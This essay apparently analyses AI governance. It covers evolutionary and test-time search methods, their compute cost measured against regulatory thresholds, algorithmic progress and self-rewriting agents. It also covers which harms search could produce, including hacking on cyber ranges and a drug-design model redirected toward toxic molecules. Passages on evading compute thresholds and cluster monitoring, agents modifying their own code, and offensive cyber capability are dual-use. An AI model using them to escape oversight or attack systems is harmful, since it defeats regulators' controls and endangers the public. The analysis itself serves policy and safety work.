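| Full TTT-Discover | 1,203 |
| Best human kernel | 1,371 |

Reusing earlier solutions gave most of the improvement, and weight updates were almost useless without it. But the search beat the human record only when it combined reuse with training aimed at the best result.

### Results against people and larger systems

The team reported every problem it tried. The table shows the main results with gpt-oss-120b. "Independent attempts" means the best of 25,600 attempts by the same model, with no reuse or training.

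| Task | Best human | Earlier AI system | Independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 (AlphaEvolve) | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50317 (AlphaEvolve) | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 (AlphaEvolve) | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
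| GPU kernel on an H100, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Fishing-net programming contest (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 (ShinkaEvolve) | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Production-planning contest (higher), millions | 847.67 | 848.37 (ALE-Agent) | 772.43 | 848.41 |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data (higher) | 0.64 | 0.70 (OpenEvolve) | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The goal in each of the three mathematical tasks is to find a function that proves a tighter bound on a constant. The two contests had already ended, but TTT-Discover's programs would have won them against hundreds of human competitors. The search set no record on the second autocorrelation inequality or in a second kernel competition, where people stayed slightly ahead.

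Some of these margins are tiny, but the kernel result is large and useful. On an older chip, the A100, the new kernel took less than half as long to run as the best human-written one, although the search had measured speed only on H100s.

The comparison with AlphaEvolve is less clear because AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini 2.0 models, which are older than gpt-oss-120b. On the Erdős problem, even independent attempts by gpt-oss-120b beat AlphaEvolve, so part of the advantage probably came from the better model. This is still a concern for regulators, because it means a free model can sometimes break a record without a clever search method.

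The search also had help from existing solutions. In the fishing-net contest, it started with an earlier AI system's program, which would have placed fifth, and in the gene-activity task it started with a widely used method developed by people.

### Smaller models, and one graphics card

TTT-Discover also worked with Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with only 8 billion parameters. It beat the human records on both autocorrelation inequalities, fell just short of the human record on the Erdős problem, and matched the best known packings of 26 and 32 circles.

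*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) had already set a record on the 26-circle problem with a similar model, a version of Qwen3-8B that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its much larger R1 model. The best run with fixed weights also beat AlphaEvolve, so beating it didn't require weight updates. The updates did make the search more reliable. After 65 steps, three runs with updates averaged 2.63598, while three without averaged 2.63542, just below AlphaEvolve's 2.63586.

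These runs can fit on a single machine. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (Riaz, Umer et al., 2026) ran a variant of TTT-Discover with Qwen3-8B on one workstation graphics card for about 32 hours per problem. The system trains five sets of added weights and rewards attempts on which the five disagree, which keeps the search from settling on one type of solution. It reached 2.6359 on the circle problem after 384 attempts, whereas TTT-Discover's full run used 25,600.

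But circle packing results make small searches look stronger than they are. On the other three problems, Riaz and colleagues scored worse than the human records. Converted to the units in the table, their scores are about 1.561 and 0.856 on the autocorrelation inequalities and 0.3822 on the Erdős problem. One graphics card was enough to match a record on the most heavily studied test problem, but the harder problems needed a longer search or a better model.

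### A written memory instead of new weights

*Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that weight updates may often be unnecessary. Its method keeps the search procedures of TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve but replaces weight updates with written notes. After every two steps, the model reads the latest results and revises two sets of notes. One set contains practical lessons, such as which coding mistakes to avoid, and the other describes the ideas behind changes that raised the score. Every later prompt includes the practical lessons, and for half of the new attempts, the prompt also includes an instruction to apply one of the ideas to the starting program.

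This method, called memory evolution, beat the published results for weight updates in every comparison across five mathematical problems and three models. On the Erdős problem, where lower is better, it reached 0.380862 with gpt-oss-120b, compared with 0.380876 for weight updates and about 0.380945 for the same search without either method. In the runs where Liu and colleagues measured computation, memory evolution used 83–85% fewer FLOP than weight updates.

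The margins are small, and Liu and colleagues took the weight-update scores from the original papers instead of repeating the runs. They also tested only mathematical problems, so memory may not replace weight updates on tasks like the GPU kernel task, where the updates made a big difference. Still, the result matters for policy because memory evolution never changes the model, so all its compute is inference compute.

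### How much compute does a run take?

Yuksekgonul and colleagues give enough detail to estimate the compute of a TTT-Discover run. An average attempt has a prompt of 3,000 tokens and an answer of 16,000, most of it reasoning. The total is therefore:

50 steps × 512 attempts × 19,000 tokens ≈ 4.9 × 10^8 tokens

According to OpenAI's model card, gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5.1 billion of them for each token. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, running the model takes 5 × 10^18 FLOP. Training it on the same tokens adds up to three times that amount, for a total of up to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP.

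The same arithmetic gives about 3 × 10^19 FLOP for Qwen3-8B, which uses all its parameters for every token. Liu and colleagues measured 2.6 to 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP in their own accounting of such runs, so the estimate is about right.

Training the base models took far more compute. OpenAI reports in its model card that gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, which is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran at 30% of peak speed. Alibaba reports that it trained the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. At the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen3-8B. Alibaba also used its larger models to help train the small ones.

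| Computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Memory evolution with Qwen3-8B, one problem | 4 to 6 × 10^18 |
| TTT-Discover with gpt-oss-120b, one problem | 2 × 10^19 |
| Training Qwen3-8B | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Training gpt-oss-120b | 2 × 10^24 |
| EU threshold | 10^25 |
| Threshold in American rules | 10^26 |

A TTT-Discover run would have to be 500,000 times larger to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and five million times larger to reach the American one. Somebody could run it on 500,000 different problems before using as much compute as the EU threshold, although at $500 each this would cost $250 million.

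The search used only about one part in 100,000 of the compute behind the result. OpenAI used the rest to train the base model, which it then made freely available. Compute rules can therefore affect such a search no later than when a developer trains the base model, and neither of these models seems to have reached even the lower threshold.

The FLOP totals leave out the computation used to evaluate candidate programs. In the mathematical tasks, each program could run for up to ten minutes. If all 25,600 had run for the full ten minutes, they would have taken 178 days on one machine, or less than a day on 200. The machines needed are mostly ordinary processors, like those that ran FunSearch's evaluators.

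### How much depends on the base model?

Search adds much less to a weak model than to a strong one. Wang and colleagues also tried ThetaEvolve with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The model's best circle packing scored 2.52 with weight updates, and 2.25 without them after three times as many steps. A simple arrangement of the circles in five rows scores higher than both, at 2.541.

One way to strengthen a small model is to train it on records of earlier searches. In *EVOLUTION FINE-TUNING*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model to run evolutionary searches on 371 tasks, and kept about 156,000 examples of changes from one program to another. They then trained models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, called Finch, on changes that had improved the score. On 22 tasks left out of training, the Finch models did 10.22% better on average than the models they started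 from. Training on more tasks also helped, so some skill at improving programs seems to carry over between problems.

In the main set of tests, though, the average gain was only 1.6% for the 2-billion-parameter model, compared with 10.2% for the 9-billion-parameter model. Even the largest Finch model scored 1.94 on circle packing after 100 iterations of OpenEvolve. With test-time training, an 8-billion-parameter Finch model matched the circle-packing record but still did worse than gpt-oss-120b on the Erdős problem. Lee and colleagues conclude that models of this size still struggle to break records.

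The clearest evidence comes from *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which splits the work between two models. Qwen3-8B suggests what to change, and GLM-5.2, a much stronger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, writes the program. Only Qwen3-8B learns during the search. One test was to pack irregular pieces as tightly as possible, a task on which the best human program scores 89.10 out of 100. The other used the GPU kernel from the TTT-Discover experiments.

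| Setup | Packing score (higher is better) | Kernel time in microseconds (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B learns and writes the whole program | 41.63 | 9,665 |
| Qwen3-8B suggests without learning, GLM-5.2 writes | 84.85 | 1,257 |
| Qwen3-8B suggests and learns, GLM-5.2 writes | 91.89 | 1,226 |

Most of the difference came from letting the stronger model write the program. Training the small model then added enough to pass the human packing record. So a weak model can't reach the top results on these tasks through search, but somebody with a strong model doesn't need to train that model. In a separate packing test, having gpt-oss-120b write the program and training a small model cost about $120 and scored 83.19, while training gpt-oss-120b itself cost $283 and scored 83.72.

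Jiang and colleagues also found that by August 2026 the leading entry in the public competition was faster than TTT-Discover's kernel, taking 1,128 microseconds on their setup compared with 1,262.

### From records to dangerous capability

Anyone applying these methods to a dangerous task would need an evaluator for it. Wang and colleagues say the evaluator must be "unhackable", meaning that a program can't get a high score without doing the task well. TTT-Discover currently works only when the score can rise by small amounts, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues name tasks with rare or all-or-nothing rewards as the most important unsolved problem. A kernel can get slightly faster at every step, but an attack on a computer system usually either works or fails, although some hacking tasks, such as fuzzing, allow partial credit.

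Search is harder to apply to biology. In the gene-activity task, the evaluator only checked how well a program predicted data that the researchers had held back, which is weak evidence that search can make biological discoveries. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed the result, warned that better scores on such tasks don't always lead to new biological insight. The problem would be much worse for somebody designing a pathogen, because no program can reliably score how a new organism would behave in people.

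Each run also solves only one problem. TTT-Discover produces one good program, and its training may leave the model's typical attempts poor, so a run doesn't make a small model more capable in general. This doesn't reassure me much about computer security, where one working attack can do a lot of damage and a run on the next problem costs only another $500.

Some of the skill may also carry over to other problems. After Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on circle packing, it did better than the original model on other mathematical problems.

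### How far behind are open models?

Because the base model matters so much, the danger from this kind of search depends on how good open-weight models are. In late 2026 they trail the best closed models by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since closed models first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI finds that the lag on its general index of capabilities has averaged four months since January 2026.

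The lag is longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scores where closed models did six to seven months earlier.

By these measures, gpt-oss-120b is an old model, and a search started today could use a much stronger one. If the lag stays the same, a dangerous hacking ability that first appears in a closed model will reach open models about half a year later, even without search. Search could shorten that delay for tasks with a good evaluator. The companies with the best closed models can run the same searches, so they will probably see most such abilities first. But they would have only a few months to warn others and fix what they find.

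## Can search find better training methods and so lower the compute a powerful model needs?

Each year, better training methods cut the compute needed to reach a given capability several-fold. Search has begun to contribute, but its measured effect is small so far. AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Google's Gemini by about 1%, and the best-known self-improving agents don't change how models are trained. AI systems that carry out research more generally may already contribute much more. But testing a new method takes compute, so most of this work happens at companies with huge numbers of chips. Falling compute requirements are a serious problem for any fixed compute threshold, though they probably won't let an obscure group build a dangerous model before the big developers do.

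### How a model slips under a threshold

A compute threshold is measured in FLOP, and a better training method reaches the same capability with fewer FLOP. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as this reduction, whether it comes from better algorithms or better data.

Suppose a law covers models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, and a dangerous model takes that much to train today. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, somebody could train an equally dangerous model next year with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The year after, it would take 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is also below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

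The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years, so old and new models have rarely taken the same ones. The group got around this by giving every model a capability C and every test a difficulty D, and fitting this formula:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α is a constant for each test. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. With 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, the group could put all the models on one scale, even those with no test in common. It then used data on training compute to separate gains due to better methods from gains due to more compute. Epoch AI, where several of the researchers work, estimates from this that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each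 year.

Other estimates differ a lot. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares an older figure of threefold a year, from data up to 2023, with its own range of 16-fold to 60-fold. The last column below shows how many H100 chips a year-long job would need after three years of progress at each rate, if it needs ten thousand today (about 10^26 FLOP).

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Time for a tenfold fall | H100s needed after three years |
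|---|---|---|---|
| Older figure, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 25 months | 370 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 15 months | 46 |
| MIRI, low end | 16 times | 10 months | 2 or 3 |
| MIRI, high end | 60 times | 7 months | less than 1 |

The bottom row is hard to believe. MIRI's analysis measures catch-up, which is how fast later models reach a level that another model has already reached, so the result depends on how wasteful the first model was. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that most of the result comes from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for poor methods. The commenter expects that excluding those two would give something close to the older estimates. It is still reasonable for regulators to care about catch-up, since a threshold based on a wasteful model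 will go out of date quickly.

At the sceptical end, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably raised compute efficiency by less than a factor of ten in total, or about 30% a year. It attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to distillation, where a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DeepSeek's version of Qwen3-8B, which set the circle-packing record described in the previous section, was made this way. The small model's own FLOP count is low, but it leaves out the compute used to train the larger one.

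### Searches that have sped up training

AlphaEvolve is the clearest case of evolutionary search improving how a developer trains a model. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the time in training a large model, and the code that runs it, called a kernel, has to split each big multiplication into pieces that suit the chip. The original AlphaEvolve paper reports that the system found better ways to split them in days, where engineers had needed months. This made the kernel 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

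A 1% saving on a training run that takes a year is less than four days. At the sixfold pace, developers in general make that much progress in about two days. The saving was still worth a lot of money to Google, and several such gains would add up.

By May 2026, Novikov and colleagues had reported larger effects. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's quality. The software company Schrödinger got roughly a fourfold speed-up in training and running models that predict the forces between atoms. Google regularly uses AlphaEvolve in designing its AI chips, and built one circuit that AlphaEvolve proposed into the next generation. Klarna's and Schrödinger's code probably had more room for improvement than Gemini's, because far fewer engineers had worked on it.

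A faster kernel usually does the same arithmetic in less time, so a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train still takes 10^26, and the law still applies to it. The run needs fewer chips or fewer weeks, which makes it harder to notice. Methods that let a model learn more from each FLOP undermine a compute threshold, but there is much less public evidence of evolutionary search finding those. AutoML-Zero, which evolved learning algorithms from scratch, mostly rediscovered known techniques.

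### Agents that rewrite themselves

A search that improved the searcher might speed up without limit. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody has built a practical one, because such proofs are out of reach for almost any realistic change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. It then repeats a cycle:

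1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring so far.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own failures and propose a new feature for itself.
3. Have the parent write that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, starting with ten and going on to more if it does well.
5. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

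Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent, so a mediocre agent can become an ancestor of the best one. After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves better editing tools and ways to review their own work. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000 in model fees.

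Zhang and colleagues also removed each of the system's two main components in turn, and the full system outperformed both reduced versions. In one version, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements to the agents never improved the process of modifying them. The other had no archive, so each agent built only on the most recent one.

The improvement is less impressive than it sounds. The search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did not change its weights. When Anthropic released that model in October 2024, it reported a score of 49% on the same benchmark with a simple scaffold written by people. The search started from a deliberately weak scaffold and reached about the score that human engineers had already achieved. Zhang and colleagues found that the new features also helped with other models and tasks, but evolved scaffolds don't always work well on new problems, and some lost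 to a majority vote on new mathematics questions.

Zhang and colleagues say that an agent like this could in principle rewrite the code that trains its own model, but they left this for future work because training such models takes so much computation. A search can test a new scaffold in hours on a few dozen programming tasks, but to test a new training method, it has to train a model.

The systems that followed have mostly refined the search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, since a strong agent can have weak offspring. Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools for itself while working on a problem, with no separate period of evolution. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a third system, Hyperagents, goes further than the Darwin Gödel Machine because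 its procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

| System | What the search changed | Effect on training models |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | an agent's scaffold | none |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | an agent's scaffold | none |
| Live-SWE-Agent | an agent's tools, during the task | none |
| AlphaEvolve on Gemini | a kernel | 1% less training time |
| AlphaEvolve at Klarna | a company's own model | twice the training speed |

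The scaffold searches are a form of search on an existing model. They can make a downloaded model more capable, but they don't reduce the compute needed to train one.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that better methods had already reduced the compute behind leading models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

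According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, added that many of the 2026 models had used far less than that.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion of the disclosure, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. But the FLOP counts do include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, so Anthropic hasn't hidden most of the compute by leaving that stage out.

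The figures in the Chinese report also show that some of the progress came from improvements in the later stage of training. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage, before reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's o3 had a higher pretraining loss than its GPT-4.5, yet scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137.

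None of this shows that evolutionary search found the methods. People found many of them, increasingly with help from AI. Their origin hardly matters for compute governance, because the methods lower the FLOP count however they were found.

Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two claims are compatible, because a company's final training run uses only part of its compute. The rest goes to experiments, generating data and reinforcement learning. A company could train every model it sells with less than 10^26 FLOP and still need an enormous data centre for the research that makes this possible.

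### Finding a method takes compute too

Many improvements in training work much better in large models than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a model is active for each token. With made-up numbers, the design might save 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 75% in a run of 10^25. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a real example. Its advantage over the networks it replaced keeps growing with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

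This hurts a small group in two ways. Its experiments may show a gain so slight that it looks like noise, so the group drops an idea that would have helped far more in a larger run. If the group does adopt the idea, it gets only the small-scale benefit.

Davidson asks whether AI could improve itself explosively with a fixed stock of chips, and he thinks the effect is minor in that case. His reasoning is based on how companies measure progress. Suppose that in 2026 a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it. The company calls this a gain of about three, but part of that gain comes from the larger run. A fairer test would use the 2026 methods with the previous year's compute, 10^25 FLOP, and might find that the old methods needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, for a gain of 2.5. The correction is small because compute grew only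 threefold between the two models. The gap is far larger for a group with a thousandth of a leading company's compute, so Davidson's argument gives little reason to think the effect would be minor there.

How much does experimental compute matter compared with researchers? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model that he takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

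software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling labour, whether human or AI, without adding compute speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. By this formula, a group with the same labour as a leading company but a thousandth of its research compute would make progress 22 times more slowly. To keep up, it would need about 285 times as much labour, and AI labour also requires chips.

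These exponents are educated guesses, and nobody has checked that they hold across a gap as wide as a thousandfold. The formula also describes average progress, so someone with a truly original idea could do better than it predicts. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and treat algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in compute. In their model, when compute growth slows, AI capability growth slows in proportion. Because the model assumes that better software alone could not keep progress going, its results are not evidence for that claim.

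### When AI does the research

Anyone can rent a capable AI model to do some of the labour, which might help a small group make up for its lack of researchers. But the large companies have the same models, stronger ones they haven't released, and far more chips to run them on.

The public knows little about how much AI already contributes to research inside these companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how a company divides its compute.

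The most detailed outside look is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, and faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmarks used, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

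That was more than many people expected. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times faster but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster, because engineers have to wait for experiments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw nothing that would stop progress from accelerating further. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already passed the level its safety policy calls dramatic acceleration.

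There are two good objections to giving AI most of the credit. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more compute. Once he counts that extra compute, the share due to AI falls below half. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's series of posts that began in 2024, suggests that Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 may have come from reasoning models instead. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, well before AI agents could do much research, and Anthropic's later speedup was about the same size.

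Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. AI finding better methods could explain this. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so two years of ordinary research and a jump in compute took effect at once. The public evidence can't yet show which explanation is right, but it does support the view that AI helps most where researchers already have plenty of chips to test its ideas.

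### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown's access effect and performance effect, which the first section introduced, make it possible to work out how long small developers stay behind. Suppose a leading developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and a small group can afford 10^23, which a hundred H100s could do in six weeks. If both use the same methods, the group has to wait until better ones have cut the compute a thousandfold:

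delay in years = log(leader's compute / group's compute) / log(yearly fall in compute)

If the compute a powerful model needs falls sixfold each year, the delay is 3.9 years. The delay is 6.3 years if the fall is threefold and 1.7 years if it is sixtyfold. Under this access effect, faster progress gives everyone else less time to prepare.

By then, the leader's 10^26 FLOP would achieve what 10^29 achieves today. This gain, called the performance effect, helps if stronger models can defend against weaker ones, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them. It helps much less against a danger with no good defence, such as a new pathogen. It also disappears if capability at some task reaches a ceiling, because extra compute then gains the leader nothing while everyone else catches up.

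The calculation assumes that new methods spread immediately, but companies guard them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that could speed up its competitors. Secrecy slows the spread of a method, at least until somebody leaks it or thinks of it independently.

Open-weight models shorten the wait far more, since they trail the best closed models by only months, as the previous section described. A small group would have little reason to wait 3.9 years to train its own model when it could download an equally capable one in under a year. Better training methods would matter to such a group mainly if developers stopped releasing strong open models.

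### Could an outsider find such a method first?

An outsider could find some better training methods. TTT-Discover found a faster kernel for part of AlphaFold than the best human-written one for around $500, and a few people with a good evaluator can make this kind of improvement. Such gains cut chip time by perhaps tens of percent, or by a factor of two or more in code that nobody has tuned before.

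To get below a threshold unnoticed, the outsider would need to cut the compute required by a factor of a hundred or a thousand before the large developers did. At the pace of sixfold a year, the whole field takes about 2.6 years to gain a factor of a hundred. Nobody has shown a search that finds savings of that size in small experiments that then hold in large models. A completely different way of learning might still work well on a few chips, and the large companies could overlook it because they have invested so heavily in the current approach. If that happened, compute governance would give no warning. But an evolutionary search for such a method would need an evaluator that could predict from a small test how well a method would work in a large model, and scale-dependent methods are the ones that such a test gets wrong.

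A secret government project is a more realistic case than a small group. It could have thousands of chips, its own researchers and perhaps stolen methods. On LessWrong, backslashN worries about Plan A, a proposed international agreement that would make algorithmic progress public and rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to exploit it. If frontier models take less than 10^26 FLOP to train, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concludes that covert projects would be easier than the plan assumes, so a pause in AI development couldn't last as long.

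A third commenter replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods discovered since have cut the compute needed to a third, so copying it would still take about 10^26 FLOP. That is ten thousand H100s running for a year, which would be hard to hide. But at the sixfold pace, the same model would need only about 280 chips two years later, so monitors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

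## What dangers could search produce, and what limits them?

Search improves whatever its evaluator measures, so anyone who wants to use it for harm needs a way to score how harmful each result is cheaply, quickly and correctly. Hacking fits this requirement best, because a computer can check whether an attack on software works. Testing a new pathogen or a propaganda campaign requires trying it on living things or on people, which is slow, expensive and hard to hide. Search can also produce harmful behaviour that nobody asked for, and a poor evaluator makes that more likely.

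### Which harms can a program score?

The score has to be cheap because a search may test thousands of candidates, and quick because each round builds on the results of the last. It has to be correct because search finds and exploits errors, as the programs that skipped most of their transactions did. Common fears about AI do very differently on this test:

| Capability | Is scoring cheap and quick? | Is the score correct? |
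|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | Yes, on a copy of the software | Usually |
| Breaking into a defended network | Yes in a simulation, no on a live target | Yes, if the simulation resembles the target |
| Designing toxic chemicals | Yes for predictions, no for laboratory tests | Predictions may fail on unfamiliar molecules |
| Designing pathogens | No, apart from predictions of some properties | Doubtful without a laboratory |
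| Persuading people | Only for someone with a large audience | Clicks are easy to count, but changed beliefs aren't |
| Planning over months or years | Only in a simulation | Only if the simulation is realistic |

Most evidence on search comes from tasks that can be scored automatically. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), for example, studied agents on fourteen open-ended problems, and included only problems with automatic evaluators that could also score unfinished work. This restriction makes sense for an experiment, but it makes results in mathematics and programming weak evidence about what search could do in biology or politics.

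### Hacking

Someone looking for a flaw in a popular program can run a copy at home and attack it as often as they like. But breaking into a company's network takes a long sequence of steps, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Researchers therefore use practice networks, called cyber ranges, where an AI agent can fail without consequences.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular tested how inference compute affects agents' performance on hacking tasks. They gave agents far larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's own tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. An attempt with the largest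 budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

The clearest case is The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test with a lower limit would have missed the ability. Even if a model used a trillion parameters for every token, 30 million tokens would take about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold.

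These experiments gave agents more inference compute but did not test evolutionary search. Each agent worked through one long attempt, summarising its earlier work when its memory filled up, and no process selected the best attempts and varied them. The results support the claim that inference compute can bring out dangerous capability, but they don't show whether evolution would bring out more than simply letting the agent continue.

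Many short attempts may be a poor substitute for one long one. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches, using the same number of tokens for each, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Separate short attempts helped least on tasks where an agent's actions have lasting effects on its surroundings, such as fixing software. They left the hacking tests out of this comparison, but breaking into a network is a task of this kind.

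Better models have mattered more than larger token budgets. In tests of seven models on two ranges, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose nearly sixfold, from 1.7 with GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). A later model, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts.

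The Last Ones simulates a weakly defended network, so its results are limited evidence about real targets. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking, so members of the public would have a harder time using these models this way. AISI estimates that recent open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, close to the lag that Epoch AI found.

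Hacking is therefore the strongest case for the bypass argument. The evaluator is good, each attempt costs little, and the necessary models are becoming more widely available. But defenders can use the same evaluator on their own software, and they don't need to hide their search.

### Chemical and biological weapons

In 2021, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, showed an arms-control conference how easily someone can turn a scoring function to harm. Its software proposed and scored new molecules, and normally avoided those it predicted to be toxic. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues made it favour them instead, and published a warning in 2022. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the software proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included known chemical weapons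 and new substances that the software predicted to be even more toxic.

The software used a neural network rather than evolution, but it was still a search guided by a score. No rule based on compute could have caught it. However, it produced only a list of predictions. The researchers chose not to narrow the list down, and nobody made any of the substances. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug design, points out that the demonstration showed how easy it was to redirect the search but did not show that the new molecules were toxic.

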